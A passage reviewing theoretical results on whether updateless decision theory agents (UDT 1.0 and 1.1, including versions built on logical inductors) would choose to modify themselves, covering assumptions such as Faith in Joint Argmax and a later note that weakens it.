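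Their simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, a version that chooses the whole policy at once. It assumes that the payoff depends only on the effective policy, so nobody rewards or punishes the act of self-modification. Every policy that includes a self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust. Any realistic agent has to work some things out as it goes.

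UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a green or red button, loses its memory, and then presses again after hearing that this is its second turn. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that it pressed red the first time, red is worth $4 and green is worth $2, so it presses red. An agent like this would have a reason to change itself into UDT 1.1.

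The second theorem therefore assumes that any policy at least as good as the agent's own is also at least as good when judged one response at a time. Together with fairness, this implies that the agent doesn't want to modify itself. The paper itself objects to this assumption, because it amounts to the agent believing, without any reason, that its decisions are good.

Their third theorem comes closer to an agent that reasons about its later decisions. It covers only modifications that change one response and don't trigger further modifications. The agent also knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will decide. The argument is as follows:

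1. A modification is worth the same as an outwardly identical ordinary action, supposing that the agent later gives the forced response anyway. This is a stronger version of the fairness assumption.
2. It is therefore worth no more than the best available combination of an ordinary action now and a response later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if the later response is whichever one turns out to be part of the best combination, even though it may not know which one that is.
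4. A coordination assumption makes this the response that the agent's own rule will choose later, and the agent knows that it follows the rule.
5. The modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action.

Step 3 is the difficult one. It relies on an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, which is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An agent with limited computing power may not have this confidence. For example, suppose it estimates that a particular later response is worth 0.8, but that whatever response it ends up choosing is worth only 0.7. It would then prefer to force the response it knows about, even if more thinking would have led it to something better.

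The paper does not prove a theorem of this kind for logical inductors. Poor early beliefs are one obstacle, and the size of the observations is another. After the agent thinks for longer, its new "observation" is its whole list of new prices. A sentence describing that list is far too long for the inductor to have a price for it at the earlier stage.

Eisenstat has proposed a construction, Bayesian Logical Induction, that gives these long sentences prices too. The prices at stage n + 1 equal the prices at stage n conditional on the sentence that describes the new prices. Each step is then a Bayesian update, so an early stage counts as a proper prior for the later ones. But an inductor can meet the requirements by being certain that its prices will never change. This belief is false, and it gives the next price change probability zero.

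The paper suggests that further requirements would help. For example, the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and an agent that believes a general statement should believe its instances. The paper conjectures that some version of these requirements will let UDT 1.0 work on a logical inductor without choosing to modify itself. Demski helped design a version of UDT for inductors in 2023, but it did not lead to such a theorem, and the paper describes that version as not very good.

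*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and undated note on a personal website, tries to weaken the assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. It first lets the agent underestimate the value of its later choice by up to ε. The conclusion then becomes that a modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. This is easy to verify because the argument uses the assumption only once and no other step increases the error.

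The note then claims that the error tends to zero on average if the agent chooses in the manner of a boundedly rational inductive agent. This requires one of two further conditions:

- **Independence.** The agent's choice after one observation carries no information about its choice after another. The note also needs one response to be best whatever the agent does elsewhere, and offers a weaker condition that guarantees only the best result within a limited set of situations.
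- **Exploration.** The agent commits to trying every combination of an ordinary action and a later response infinitely often, but on a share of steps that tends to zero. It never has to try a self-modification, because the outwardly identical action followed by the forced response earns the same payoff.

The note shows no sign of peer review, so its longer proofs deserve caution. Even if the proofs are correct, they concern averages over infinitely many rounds in which each combination keeps the same average payoff. They don't cover an agent that has to decide once, using its early beliefs, whether to commit to a policy. The second condition also reintroduces forced exploration, which is dangerous when some ordinary actions are irreversible.
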